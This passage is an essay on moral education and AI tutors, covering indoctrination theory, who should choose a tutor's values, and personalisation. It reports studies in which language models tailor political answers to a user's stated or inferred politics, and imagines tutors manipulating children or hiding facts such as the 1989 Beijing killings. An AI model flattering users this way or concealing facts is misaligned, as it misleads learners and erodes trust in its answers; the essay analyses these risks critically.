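In 2012 Hong Kong's government planned a school subject, Moral and National Education, to strengthen pupils' identification with China. Schools could start teaching it that September and would have to teach it within a few years. That summer, parents and teachers read a government-funded teaching booklet that called the Communist Party "progressive, selfless and united". Tens of thousands of people marched in July. Pupils led by Scholarism, a group whose best-known member, Joshua Wong, was 15, then occupied the area outside government headquarters, and some protesters went on hunger strike. On 8 September, the day before a legislative election, the chief executive, Leung Chun-ying, dropped the deadline and let schools choose whether to teach the subject. The government shelved the curriculum guide a month later.

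The protesters had stopped one subject but had not permanently limited the government's power over the curriculum. Pro-Beijing politicians blamed the much larger protests of 2019 on liberal studies, a compulsory subject in which older pupils debated current affairs. The national security law that Beijing imposed in June 2020 requires national security education in schools and universities. In 2021 Citizenship and Social Development replaced liberal studies. The new subject has fewer hours, is graded pass or fail, includes a study trip to mainland China and uses textbooks that need official approval.

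Before the new subject was introduced, publishers of liberal studies textbooks submitted them for a voluntary government review, and in 2020 they released editions that cut or softened passages on civil disobedience and the separation of powers. Developers who need a place on a whitelist face similar pressure.

### Moral reasoning without set answers

Some American educators tried to avoid these conflicts by having schools teach pupils how to think about values instead of which values to hold. Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon set out one such method, values clarification, in *Values and Teaching* (1966). They counted a belief as a value only if a person had chosen it freely, from alternatives, after considering the consequences, and then cherished it, affirmed it publicly and acted on it repeatedly. Teachers used questions and ranking exercises to help pupils find out what they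 valued, and were not supposed to judge the answers.

The method became popular in the 1970s, but critics soon pointed out that nothing in the definition rules out a bad value. A pupil could choose racism freely, cherish it and act on it every day. *Values and Teaching* includes a conversation in which a pupil asks whether the class may decide for itself about honesty in tests. The teacher replies that pupils may choose their own value, but that he will insist on honest tests, a rule his method gave him no way to justify. Religious parents objected to the relativism, and reviewers found little evidence that the exercises changed pupils' values or behaviour. In 1988 Harmin himself conceded that the emphasis on neutrality had probably undermined traditional morality.

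Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist at Harvard, also rejected values clarification as relativist. He thought that moral reasoning develops through a fixed series of stages, from avoiding punishment, through winning approval and respecting the law, to universal principles of justice. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Pupils could answer either way, and the teacher drew out their reasons and presented arguments one stage above their own. The method therefore ranked pupils' reasons according to a moral theory, which placed universal principles of justice highest.

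Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg's theory undervalued care for particular people, a concern she heard more often from women. Teachers complained that a pupil who reasoned well about Heinz might still steal from a classmate, and schools had to deal with the theft. Kohlberg came to agree after several years of work in schools, and wrote in 1978 that moral education has to be partly "indoctrinative" and that teachers must stand for particular values as well as ask questions. He turned to "just community" schools, where pupils and staff made and enforced rules together. By the 1990s many American schools preferred character education, which openly teaches virtues such as honesty and respect.

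Values clarification and Kohlberg's method both work the way many developers want a chatbot to work, by asking good questions and leaving the conclusion to the user. They suit the question about abortion. But if a pupil approved of slavery, a tutor using values clarification would have nothing to say to her, and one using Kohlberg's method could only hope that better reasoning led her to the right answer.

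### Which settlements work for AI tutors

Opt-outs, textbook approval and school inspection all assume a known lesson, which an AI tutor provides only for the planned course.

| Settlement | What it relies on | With an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an activity | The school schedules it | Works for planned lessons, but pupils can still raise the subject |
| No forced profession | The school's demands on pupils are visible | Works |
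| Opt-out with notice | The school knows the lesson in advance | Works for planned units only |
| Rules for teachers | Someone checks how teachers behave | Works if someone tests the tutor |
| Compulsory pluralist course | Teachers follow the programme | Works, and is easier to verify |
| Textbook approval | The text stays the same | Works for course files, but not for the model's answers |
| Inspection | A sample of lessons is typical | Works, probably better than in a classroom |

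The rule from *Barnette* is the easiest to apply to an AI tutor, because it limits what the tutor may demand of pupils, whatever it explains to them. A school can check whether pupils must agree with a statement to finish a unit, or lose marks for their conclusions about abortion. It should also check what the tutor records, since pupils could come under pressure later if there is a log of who declined to agree.

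Opt-outs are much harder to apply to an AI tutor. Suppose a six-year-old in Montgomery County asks a tutor for a story to practise reading, and it writes one about a girl with two mothers. The court order covers "any other similar book", but no one could have warned the parents about a story the tutor had only just written. A district could send notices about planned units and let families block whole topics in everything else the tutor produces, but the filter might miss the story about the two mothers or block a factual answer about marriage law.

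Edward Schempp refused an exemption because a child who leaves the classroom does so in front of everyone. An AI tutor can avoid this by offering a child a different story without drawing attention to the child. This also wouldn't disrupt the class, and disruption was one of Montgomery County's reasons for ending opt-outs.

Many American states have boards that approve textbooks, and China's whitelists and Idaho's proposed list of tools serve a similar purpose for software. A board can approve a tutor's course files as it would a book, but it can judge the tutor's answers only from a sample, and that approval should lapse when the developer changes the model. If a board approved a tutor by name for six years, as it might approve a textbook, the approval would soon cover a version the board had never tested.

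AI tutors may be easier to inspect than teachers. A school inspector sees only a few lessons, and the teacher knows she is there. An inspector of tutors could test every product with simulated pupils, much as Timoneda did with simulated users, and leave children's conversations private. Parents who challenged a tutor in court could use the results to show what it tells pupils, whereas LeBel had only a programme and a textbook to go on. If parents had only the system prompt, the reasoning in *Mahmoud* might let a court treat it like the guidance to Montgomery County's teachers. The prompt would be weaker evidence than test results, though, because a model doesn't always follow its instructions.

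The Beutelsbach principles govern how a teacher behaves, so they don't require a fixed text, but they do assume a class. In Reinhardt's easiest case, pupils disagree with one another and the teacher only has to moderate. An AI tutor usually has one pupil and no classmates to contradict her, so it is more like a teacher whose pupils all agree, and it has to supply the missing views itself. A tutor that adapts its position to the pupil's politics, as some models did in Timoneda's tests, does the opposite.

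Public protest also depends on people seeing what has changed. Hong Kong's parents could organise in 2012 because they had a booklet to read and several years before the subject became compulsory. A ministry could make a similar change overnight by editing an AI tutor's system prompt, and parents would not know what to protest against unless the ministry had to publish the prompt and announce changes in advance.

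## What separates teaching values from indoctrination

The European Court of Human Rights forbids states to aim at indoctrination, and the Beutelsbach Consensus forbids teachers to practise it, but people disagree about what counts as indoctrination. According to *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, many who make the accusation are only pointing to lessons they dislike. To tell fair accusations from partisan ones, philosophers have tried to define indoctrination by a lesson's content, the teacher's method or intention, and the outcome for the pupil.

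### Four marks and their counterexamples

Indoctrination can't be defined simply as teaching an ideology as true. Beddor (2023) imagines a "Darwinist re-education center" whose inmates recite *The Origin of Species* and scrub latrines if they express doubts. After two years they believe fervently in evolution. This is plainly indoctrination, although evolution is well-supported science and not an ideology. The definition is also too broad. Ranalli (2022) points out in *Indoctrination* that ordinary civics lessons promote democracy, which is an ideology too.

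If indoctrination is defined by its method, a teacher indoctrinates by bypassing pupils' reason, for instance by punishing questions. But Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, whom Ranalli quotes, observe that religious and political indoctrinators often teach standard arguments against heresies. Pupils taught this way can win a debate without ever considering that the other side might be right. Bypassing reason can also be harmless, since children have to accept some principles of reasoning before they can question anything. Some theorists conclude that indoctrination is unavoidable or even desirable. The British philosopher Michael Hand rejects both claims in *Does indoctrination still matter?* (2025).

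Ivan Snook, in *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), defined indoctrination by intention: a teacher indoctrinates if she intends her pupils to believe something "regardless of the evidence". But a sincere teacher who was herself indoctrinated might think the evidence is on her side and want pupils to follow it, yet ridicule every objection, as her own teachers did. Her pupils may end up as closed to argument as if she had planned it. For this reason Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, defines indoctrination by its result, whatever the teacher intends.

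Supporters of the outcome view disagree about which outcome matters. Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, says it is a "non-evidential style of belief", meaning that the pupil's belief isn't based on reasons and evidence. Callan and Arena say it is closed-mindedness, meaning that the pupil can't or won't give due regard to contrary reasons because she is too emotionally attached to the belief. Their definition excludes credulity and laziness, so a pupil who saves effort by accepting whatever a chatbot tells her would not count as indoctrinated, though she could under Siegel's. All three treat indoctrination as a matter of degree and think people can recover from it.

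Any view that defines indoctrination by its outcomes faces the problem of luck. Suppose a teacher explains both sides of the argument about eating meat, and one pupil who adores her treats a passing remark as beyond question. The teaching contributed to that outcome, but the teacher did nothing wrong. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, suggests judging teachers by the outcomes they risk, not only by those that happen to follow. Combined with Siegel's view, this gives a workable definition, on which teaching indoctrinates to the extent that it is likely to make pupils hold beliefs without regard to reasons. The definition covers the re-education centre and the sincere but mocking teacher, but not the teacher with one devoted pupil. It also covers a lesson that leaves children dogmatically certain that the Earth is round, though not every mild case is worth worrying about.

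### Teaching a view as correct or as open

A teacher can explain a view without trying to make pupils accept it. Hand calls teaching directive if the teacher intends to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and non-directive if she intends not to. Because the distinction depends on intention, a teacher can lecture for an hour on both sides of the abortion debate and still be teaching non-directively. Guiding pupils to a mathematical proof through questions is directive, since the teacher intends them to accept the result.

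Tillson objects that two teachers could behave identically and differ only in their intentions, which would make the distinction useless in practice. He looks instead at what teachers do, including which answers they mark wrong, whether they say "we believe" or "I believe", and small signals such as nodding at one pupil's opinion and raising an eyebrow at another's.

Warnick and Smith propose a middle course, "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher gives her position and reasons but also asks pupils to consider why she might be wrong. Tillson accepts this for some questions but argues that if a teacher used it for everything, pupils would be as unsure that dinosaurs existed as they are about what killed them.

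### Hand's epistemic criterion

Hand's epistemic criterion is a rule for choosing between the two kinds of teaching. "Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge and evidence. He set the rule out in 2008 and still defends it in *Revisited* (2025). Reconstructed from his writings, the argument runs:

1. The central aim of education is to make pupils able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. If a teacher stays neutral on a claim that the evidence settles, pupils learn that agreement among people, not evidence, justifies belief.
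3. Teachers should therefore teach settled claims directively.
4. If the evidence is inconclusive, it can't reliably persuade pupils by itself, so a teacher who sets out to persuade them has to use pressure or manipulation.
5. Pupils who acquire a belief in this way don't hold it because of evidence, so new evidence hardly affects it. They have been indoctrinated.
6. Teachers should therefore teach unsettled claims non-directively.

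Warnick and Smith reject step 2 because when a mathematics teacher withholds an answer, pupils infer that she wants them to find it, not that there isn't one. Tillson agrees, and instead bases the duty to teach settled claims on the harm that error can do. If only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer, they would wrong a smoker if none of them told him.

Tillson also rejects step 4. Hand accepts that reasonable people can believe in God on their reading of ambiguous evidence. A teacher could explain that reading honestly and convince a pupil without manipulation. Tillson still thinks she shouldn't teach that reading as true, because the pupil would come away more confident than the evidence allows. This defends the rule but weakens its connection with indoctrination. A tutor that argued honestly for one side of the abortion debate would be teaching badly, but not necessarily indoctrinating.

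Hand thinks that moral questions can be settled too. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, he divides moral standards into justified ones (keep your promises), controversial ones (do not eat meat) and unjustified ones (do not masturbate). His argument for the justified group begins with three facts: people are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, they care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, and there isn't enough of everything to go round. Conflict is therefore always likely. To keep the peace, people need to hold themselves and one another to basic rules against killing, harming, stealing and lying, and to rules that require fairness and help for those in need.

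*Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* contends that Hand's argument fails on its own terms and could lead a teacher to indoctrinate by accident. Slavery shows one possible weakness. Hand assumes rough equality between people, but slaveholders kept power for centuries because they were organised and armed and the people they enslaved were not, so self-interest gave them little reason to stop. Hand could answer that his argument also relies on sympathy for others, and that rough equality is a fact about individuals, not armies. The epistemic criterion doesn't depend on Hand's argument. It requires only that the case against slavery be decisive, and no defence of slavery survives scrutiny.

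*Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) raises the more practical objection that teachers may mistake a controversial standard for a settled one. Hand's list of unjustified standards includes "do not engage in homosexual acts", and many of the parents who sued Montgomery County would say he has made this mistake. As a safeguard, Tillson requires a consensus of experts, which works well for vaccines but much less well for ethics, where it is unclear who the experts are. A developer's misjudgment could affect every pupil who uses the tutor, rather than just one teacher's classes.

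### Social disagreement and public values

The simplest alternative to Hand's criterion is to treat a question as open if many people disagree about it, so that teachers don't have to judge the evidence. But some people deny that the Holocaust happened, and a teacher who told her class that the question was open would mislead them. Defenders of this alternative can count only reasonable disagreement, but then someone has to judge which views are reasonable, as Hand's criterion already requires.

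Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, two American education researchers, focus on live political disputes. They argue that if voters are about to decide on a ban on same-sex marriage, a teacher who asserts one right answer doesn't prepare pupils to take part. In *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) replies that a teacher can run a real discussion and still aim for pupils to reach the view the evidence supports.

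A criterion based on live politics also lets whoever controls public debate decide which questions teachers treat as open. In 1850 American politicians fought over slavery constantly, so a teacher would have had to present its morality as an open question. In China the censors have removed public dispute about June 1989, so a teacher could present the official account as settled. Defenders could answer that neither case involves free debate among equals, because enslaved people couldn't vote and Chinese citizens can't publish freely, but this answer relies on democratic values.

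Matthew Clayton and David Stevens argue that because citizens have to pay for state schools, the schools' aims must be acceptable to everyone who is committed to freedom, equality and fair cooperation. In their view, a school may teach that these values are correct, but not that a religion or any other complete view of life is. A government can't meet this standard just by publishing a list of values, because free and equal citizens must be able to accept them.

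Tillson objects that people can be committed to freedom and equality and still reject well-established science, so schools might have to treat vaccine safety as an open question. Clayton and Stevens can reply that schools may take a stand where citizens need the facts to fulfil their duties to others. But a government has to judge whether a disputed claim is true before it can tell whether disbelief would do harm. Tillson concludes that governments can't avoid taking sides. His objection is strong for factual disputes but weaker for religious ones, because a government can run schools without deciding who is right about religion.

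| Criterion | June 1989 in Beijing | Should abortion be legal? | Was slavery wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and argument (Hand) | Teach the killings as fact | Open everywhere | Yes, in any period |
| Social disagreement | Fact, unless enough people dispute it | Open where many people disagree | Yes today, but open in the US in 1850 |
| Live political dispute (Hess and McAvoy) | Fact where no political dispute exists, but a censor can hide one | Open where politicians or voters contest it | Yes today, but open in the US in 1850 |
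| Public values (Clayton and Stevens) | Fact, because citizens need it to judge a government | Probably open | Yes |

In a democracy divided over abortion, all four criteria give the same answers today. They give different answers when a developer sells one tutor in many countries. Hand's criterion leaves the abortion question open everywhere, because the arguments are the same in every country. The two criteria based on disagreement could allow a tutor to present abortion rights as settled where hardly anyone contests them.

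Public values might not leave the question of abortion open either. John Rawls, the philosopher who did most to develop this approach, suggested in a footnote that any reasonable balance of political values supports a right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. He later said this was his opinion, not an argument. Many opponents of abortion also believe in freedom and equality, and think these values protect the fetus.

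### What changes with an AI tutor

Snook's definition of indoctrination requires intention, which an AI tutor may not have. The people who write its rules can still indoctrinate through it, as when an official orders a tutor to conceal a massacre. But the definition misses accidental slants, like the shift on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues traced to example answers nobody had chosen for their politics. *Indoctrination and social context* (2017) fits such cases better, because it describes how indoctrination can arise from a whole system in which people with authority each contribute to closed-mindedness. With a tutor, those with authority could be the developer, the ministry and the school.

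Hand's distinction between directive and non-directive teaching also depends on intention, so Tillson's list of observable behaviours works better for an AI tutor. The tutor can signal approval or doubt without facial expressions, for example by praising one answer warmly and following another with three sceptical questions. A school can count these signals in test conversations.

An AI tutor can also return to a subject every evening, with no classmates there to object. Even honest arguments become a kind of pressure if they never stop, so a tutor that keeps trying to change a child's mind on an open question fails the method test, however good its reasons are.

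Good teachers choose examples that suit the pupil, and an AI tutor can do the same without manipulating the child. The tutor manipulates the child when it picks an argument because it will work on that child rather than because it is a good reason. For example, if a tutor has learned that a girl fears losing her friends, it could tell her that all kind people support abortion rights, or that all kind people oppose them. A later section covers experiments on how well AI persuades people.

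Children's trust creates a further problem for Hand. In a 2003 article he argued, as an exception to his rule, that a teacher who persuades pupils of an unproven claim doesn't indoctrinate them if they see her as an intellectual authority on it. He thought the exception would rarely apply to religion, because most pupils know that their teachers can't settle religious questions. But a child may well think that an AI tutor can settle them. Taken literally, the exception would excuse the tutor just when the child trusts it too much, so the exception should apply only where the tutor deserves the trust.

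Omissions are the hardest case for all these definitions. A pupil who has never heard of the killings in 1989 has no false belief about them. She may think well of the government because of everything she has read, and may be willing to change her mind. By Callan and Arena's standard she isn't closed-minded, because she gives due regard to every reason available to her. A tutor that leaves out the killings without saying so therefore deceives her but doesn't clearly indoctrinate her. In a later article, Tillson explains that this is still a serious wrong because people can't fully decide how to live if others withhold relevant facts. A ministry that checked a tutor only for indoctrination could miss the omission.

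Indoctrination is hard to detect in pupils. Witmer (2023) notes that it takes a lot of work to show that someone relies on bad arguments, and that the person's attitude could have many causes besides the teaching. The teaching itself is easier to examine. Jennifer Bleazby of Monash University analysed five sets of religious teaching materials from Australian state primary schools and found that practices associated with indoctrination, such as emotional manipulation, were prevalent (Gladman, 2026, *Indoctrination teaching methods prevalent in public schools’ religious instruction programs, research shows*). Auditors could check an AI tutor's conversations for similar practices.

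### Whether mandates amount to indoctrination

Ranalli's *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), also in the table, defines indoctrination by its "epistemically insulating content", meaning claims that it is wrong even to consider the alternatives seriously. This definition suits AI tutors because an auditor can look for such content in their answers. It could apply to liberal lessons as well as authoritarian ones.

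| Definition | Promotion mandate | Neutrality mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching an ideology as true | Yes, if the values form an ideology, even a democratic one | No |
| Bypassing reason | If the tutor must suppress objections | Not usually |
| Intending belief regardless of evidence | If officials want to prevent doubt | Not if they want balance |
| Likely to produce belief without regard to reasons | Depends on how the tutor teaches the values | Unlikely |
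| Treating alternatives as wrong to consider | If the tutor presents doubt as disloyal or shameful | No |

Requiring a tutor to promote certain values is not indoctrination by definition, unless indoctrination is defined by what is taught. An AI tutor in China can teach integrity and friendliness by giving reasons and answering doubts. But if it must discuss the political system without harming the nation's image, it can't give a pupil the strongest evidence against that system, so it bypasses her reason on that subject. If it also treats her question as improper, it teaches her not to look for evidence elsewhere.

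A neutrality mandate rarely instils a belief, but it can still lead to bad teaching. Hand argues that presenting a settled moral standard as controversial is "tantamount to deception", and a tutor that treated the morality of slavery as an open question would be doing this. Silence doesn't make a lesson neutral either. According to the Blog of the APA, even a teacher who leaves the classroom walls bare has made a choice that shapes her pupils. If a school district copied the federal order and had its tutor avoid the concept of systemic racism, a pupil who asked about the wealth gap would hear only part of the debate.

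## Who may choose: the state, parents, the learner or the developer

A tutor that gives honest reasons and answers doubts doesn't indoctrinate, but someone still has to decide which values it teaches. Berkman and Plutzer's *Evolution, Creationism, and the Battle to Control America’s Classrooms* describes much of the American fight over biology lessons as a dispute about who should decide what pupils learn. The main parties with a claim to choose an AI tutor's values are the state, parents, the learner and the developer.

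### Three models and two limits

Amy Gutmann, an American political theorist, sorted the older claims into three models in *Democratic Education* (1987). *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society* (Sherry, 1988), a review of the book, explains why Gutmann rejected each model and what she kept from it.

| Model | Who decides | What Gutmann keeps | Her objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family state (Plato) | The government, which teaches one good life | Schools should form character | It is undemocratic to impose even the best life on people who don't accept it |
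| State of families (Locke) | Parents | Parents may pass on their own idea of a good life | Some parents, such as racists, won't teach children to reason, and children belong to a state as well as a family |
| State of individuals (Mill) | Educators, who stay neutral between ways of life | Children should learn to judge rival ways of life | People reasonably want children to have good character as well as choices |

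Gutmann would divide authority among citizens, parents and teachers. Citizens settle school policy by democratic means, even if they sometimes choose badly, but two limits bind them:

- **Non-repression.** Nobody may use education to restrict rational thought about different ways of life and kinds of society.
- **Non-discrimination.** Nobody may deny a child an education good enough for taking part in democratic politics.

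These limits apply to parents as well as governments. Gutmann (1993) explains in *Democracy & democratic education* that non-repression requires schools to teach truthfulness, non-violence, toleration and mutual respect, because people can't reason together without them. Non-repression is therefore not neutral. A tutor would break the first limit by hiding the killings of June 1989, and the second by steering girls away from politics.

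### The state

William Galston, another American political theorist, bases the state's claim on fairness. Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, discusses his argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A liberal state lets its citizens live in their own way.
2. People who accept this benefit should help to keep the state stable.
3. The state stays stable only if citizens have certain virtues, such as tolerance, respect for the law and loyalty.
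4. The state may therefore require schools to teach these virtues.

Galston thinks the state should not require lessons in questioning one's own way of life. Gutmann thinks such lessons are unavoidable, because citizens who share power have to weigh one another's moral arguments, and a child who learns to weigh a neighbour's beliefs can also weigh her parents'.

Brighouse objects that a liberal state needs the free consent of its citizens, and that their consent proves little if the state shaped their loyalties in childhood, before they could judge it. He likens indoctrination to putting a "loyalty drug" in the water supply. Galston's method makes the problem worse, because he recommends "a nobler, moralizing history" with a pantheon of heroes. A tutor that followed this advice might tell a pupil that Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but leave out that he enslaved more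 than 600 people. If she learned this from another chatbot, she might then distrust the lesson about equality too.

Gutmann argues that children have to acquire some values before they reflect on them. In her account, they first become people who are repelled by bigotry and only later understand the reasons against it. Brighouse accepts this psychology but adds that schools must later have pupils critically examine the values they were taught. An AI tutor could meet this condition fairly easily. It can teach a seven-year-old that it is wrong to bully a classmate over her religion. When a sixteen-year-old asks why democracy is better than one-party rule, its answer should include the best arguments against democracy.

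### Whether the state has to be democratic

Gutmann thinks the state's authority over education depends on democracy. She discusses imperial China, whose state schools and examinations opened government posts to talent for thirteen centuries and, at their best, helped many people rise. She still concludes that, by deciding how to educate future citizens, the state "usurped control of what rightly belongs to citizens".

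Even an unelected government can legitimately decide some of what an AI tutor teaches. Any government should protect children from harm, so China's limits on emotional dependence don't need voters' approval. Children also need to learn arithmetic and hygiene under any government. But a state's claim to settle contested values depends on citizens having approved those values and being able to change them. Chinese citizens can't campaign against the Party's list or vote out the people who interpret it.

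Brighouse's objection applies to the surveys a defender of the Chinese system could cite, in which most Chinese people approve of their central government. That approval counts for little as consent when the same government decides what people may learn about it.

An election isn't enough to justify a mandate either. A majority could vote for a tutor that concealed its own party's crimes, but the principle of non-repression would forbid such a tutor. How a government issues a mandate also matters. Gutmann values democratic decisions partly because citizens debate them in public and learn from the debate. An official who quietly rewrites a tutor's system prompt skips that debate, even if she works for an elected minister.

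### Parents

Parents have considerable legal rights over moral and religious teaching in Europe and the United States. The moral argument for giving them control of a tutor combines several strands:

1. Parents usually know their child better than officials do and care more about how her life goes.
2. Raising a child in line with one's deepest convictions is a central part of many people's lives. Galston calls this part of "expressive liberty".
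3. Governments that override parents tend to replace many traditions with one.
4. Parents should therefore choose the values that a tutor teaches their child.

*Liberalism and Parental Control of Education* (2000) argues that even people who prize free choice should want strong families, because adults will have fewer distinct ways of life to choose from if the state educates everyone according to its own model.

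In *The Great Sphere* (1997), Eamonn Callan argues against letting parents veto lessons that help children understand ethical diversity. He grants that parents' rights matter as much as the child's, but denies that they include a right to make a child "ethically servile", meaning unable to consider seriously whether her parents' way of life is right for her. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) limits parents' rights further by making them depend on the child's best interest.

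Galston also thinks that parents may not make their children servile. He differs from Callan mainly in worrying more about the state and the media, and *Liberalism and Parental Control of Education* predicts that state control would itself make people more servile.

Parents have a much stronger claim to add something to what a tutor teaches than to remove something from it. A Muslim family can reasonably ask the tutor to explain fasting from a believer's point of view, but not to tell a child that nobody ever leaves the faith.

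### The learner

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, argued that children have a right to an open future. *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that he distinguished a child's rights to food, shelter and protection from "rights-in-trust", which adults keep safe until she is old enough to use them. A baby can't walk, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to walk. Applied to a tutor, the argument is:

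1. Adults have a right to choose how to live.
2. A child can't use this right yet, but other people can destroy it in advance.
3. The adults around her must therefore protect it, as trustees.
4. So neither a state nor a parent may use a tutor to close off ways of life before she can judge them.

A trustee also protects a child from her own choices, so Feinberg's argument doesn't give an eight-year-old control of the settings.

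Critics point out that every upbringing closes some futures. A child who spends her afternoons on the violin won't become an Olympic gymnast. Gutmann notes that children may even have more choices if their schooling favours their society's values over others. In *No right to an open future*, Millum finds no compelling argument for a distinct right to an open future. In his view, any sound claim made in its name follows from the child's interests or from other, uncontroversial rights.

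This dispute makes little difference to what a tutor should teach. A child has an obvious interest in knowing what happened in Beijing in 1989 and how her own body works, whether or not she has a special right to an open future. A defender of Feinberg can also narrow the right, so that adults needn't keep every option open but may not deliberately hide the knowledge a child would need to choose a different life.

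### The developer

The developer's claim rests on its position in the supply chain:

1. A model leaves training with values already in it, before any school or family adjusts it.
2. Only the developer can change those values at the source.
3. A company that sells a product to children shares responsibility for the harm it does.
4. The developer should therefore set at least some of the tutor's values.

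One objection to letting the developer decide is that nobody chose it to educate their children, and it has a commercial interest in pleasing whoever pays. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses the economic term "principal", meaning someone on whose behalf an agent acts. An AI system has several principals with different interests, including its makers, its users and other people it affects, and it can serve one group almost perfectly to the detriment of another. LaCroix therefore treats the choice of values as a question of governance, in which the people affected need ways to contest decisions. Few pupils have any way to contest a developer's decisions about the values an AI tutor teaches.

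Gutmann's account of teachers suggests a narrower claim to authority for the developer. She holds that teachers should uphold non-repression, even against their own community. A developer could likewise refuse to build a tutor that hides facts or demeans some of its pupils. That wouldn't entitle the developer to decide whether a child should support abortion rights. The developer can't avoid choosing defaults, but it can publish them and let schools and families change many of them.

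### Who the user is at 8, 13 and 17

Letting users choose the values would reduce the roles of the state and the developer, but it may not end these conflicts. When the learner is a child, the "user" may be her parent, her school or the child herself.

Most age rules for online services concern data, not values. American law requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13. The EU's data protection law lets children consent for themselves at 16 and allows member states to lower that age to 13. A German act of 1921 on religious upbringing is more relevant to values. Under it, parents can't move a child of 12 to another religion against her will, and at 14 she chooses for herself. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified, likewise ties parents' guidance on belief to the child's "evolving capacities".

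A division of the settings along these lines would respect the arguments above:

| Learner's age | Parent's settings | School's settings | Her own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Add the family's outlook; keep a few subjects for home | The syllabus and age limits | Interests and examples |
| 13 | Add the family's outlook, in a setting she can see | The syllabus | Whether to hear other views as well |
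| 17 | Only with her agreement | The syllabus, for schoolwork | Her own outlook, which she can change at any time |

At 8, a child can press a button to agree to a setting, but she can't understand what she might miss, so the choice is really her parents'. At 13, she may doubt her faith or wonder whether she is gay, and she may ask the tutor before she asks anyone else. A parent who can read every conversation then has much more power over her than one who picks a religious setting, so privacy matters as much as the tutor's values. At 17, she could already vote in Austria, and it would be odd for her parents to choose the political slant of the tutor that helps her prepare to vote.

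A school's settings are easier for outsiders to check, since the school can publish them and parents can complain. A state mandate also reaches every pupil through these settings. A family's home settings shouldn't follow a child into class, partly because pupils need common material to argue about. According to Bitting's *Eamonn Callan's Creating Citizens*, Callan thinks children become reasonable citizens by talking with people from across society's divisions. They can't do this well if each has received a different account of the facts.

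Letting the child control the settings also carries a risk. A fourteen-year-old boy might ask for a tutor that shares the opinions of his favourite influencer. A trustee in Feinberg's sense would let him explore those opinions but not block the arguments against them.

### What personalisation offers and what it risks

Montgomery County's parents and teachers fought over storybooks partly because one set of lessons had to serve everyone. An AI tutor can teach a Catholic family the Church's reasoning on abortion in depth without teaching it to the family next door. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalisation within bounds* that people can legitimately disagree about values and that a personalised model may suit each of them better.

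The most immediate risk is flattery. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put political survey questions to six models released in 2024 and 2025. They compared each model's answers with those of Democratic and Republican survey respondents. On 500 highly partisan questions, they also tested what happened when the person asking declared a political identity in a single sentence:

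| What the asker revealed | Questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

All six models moved much further for the conservative than for the progressive, probably because they already assumed a left-leaning audience. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked what an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrat-favoured answer 75% of the time.

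The experiment used multiple-choice questions and no children, so it can't show how much a tutor would change its answers in a real lesson. But it suggests that the wording of a setting matters. A parent who writes "we are a conservative family" may mean only to describe her home, but the model may treat this as a request for conservative answers on everything. An instruction to explain a particular church's teaching alongside other views would leave the model less to guess.

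Accommodation on one subject can spread to others. Timoneda found that Grok adjusted its answers on gun control to users who had never mentioned guns, because it had inferred their general politics. A family's setting about religion could therefore change a tutor's answers about taxes. Five of his six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism with every user. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. All six matched their users' opinions of pineapple on pizza, so developers can make a system keep its answers consistent on serious subjects when they want to.

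A tutor could start to mirror a family's politics without anyone choosing a setting or asking it to. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models inferred people's political views from their earlier conversations, and those people mostly rated the guesses as somewhat or very accurate. A tutor that remembers a year of homework will have plenty of material for similar guesses.

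Isolation is a slower risk. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that personalised content can create echo chambers and fragment public debate. Children are more vulnerable to this than adults, who have usually met other views before choosing a source they find comfortable.

Parental settings that hide facts do the most direct harm. A child whose tutor flatters her can still ask a different question, but if the tutor denies that contraception exists, or that anyone has left her religion, she has no reason to ask one.

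### Bounds on personalisation

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control. National or international rules set the outer limits, organisations such as developers add their own restrictions, and users adjust the model within what remains. This would stop a parent from ordering illegal content. But it ranks the state first whatever the state demands, so in China the national rules would require the tutor to hide the killings of 1989.

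A floor, a minimum that no mandate or setting may override, needs to be defined by its content. Gutmann's two limits, non-repression and non-discrimination, supply most of that content. Non-repression allows a setting to change which outlook a tutor explains first and in most depth, but not to falsify settled facts or conceal that other outlooks exist. Non-discrimination bars parents from giving a daughter a weaker science tutor than her brother's. By Feinberg's argument, a child should also learn about her settings, in words she can understand, and gain control of them as she grows up.

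The developer also has to test whether the tutor stays accurate when users reveal their politics, which they can do without declaring a party. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests three other cues: politically loaded terms, slanted premises and details about the user's background. A tutor that stays accurate when a parent's profile mentions religion could still accept a false assumption in the child's question.

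### A parent, a child and a fossil

Suppose a parent sets a home tutor to teach, as science, that God created the Earth a few thousand years ago. Her ten-year-old daughter asks how old dinosaur fossils are. To obey, the tutor would have to say the evidence points to thousands of years. In fact, dinosaurs other than birds died out about 66 million years ago, and geologists date their fossils by measuring radioactive decay in nearby volcanic rock.

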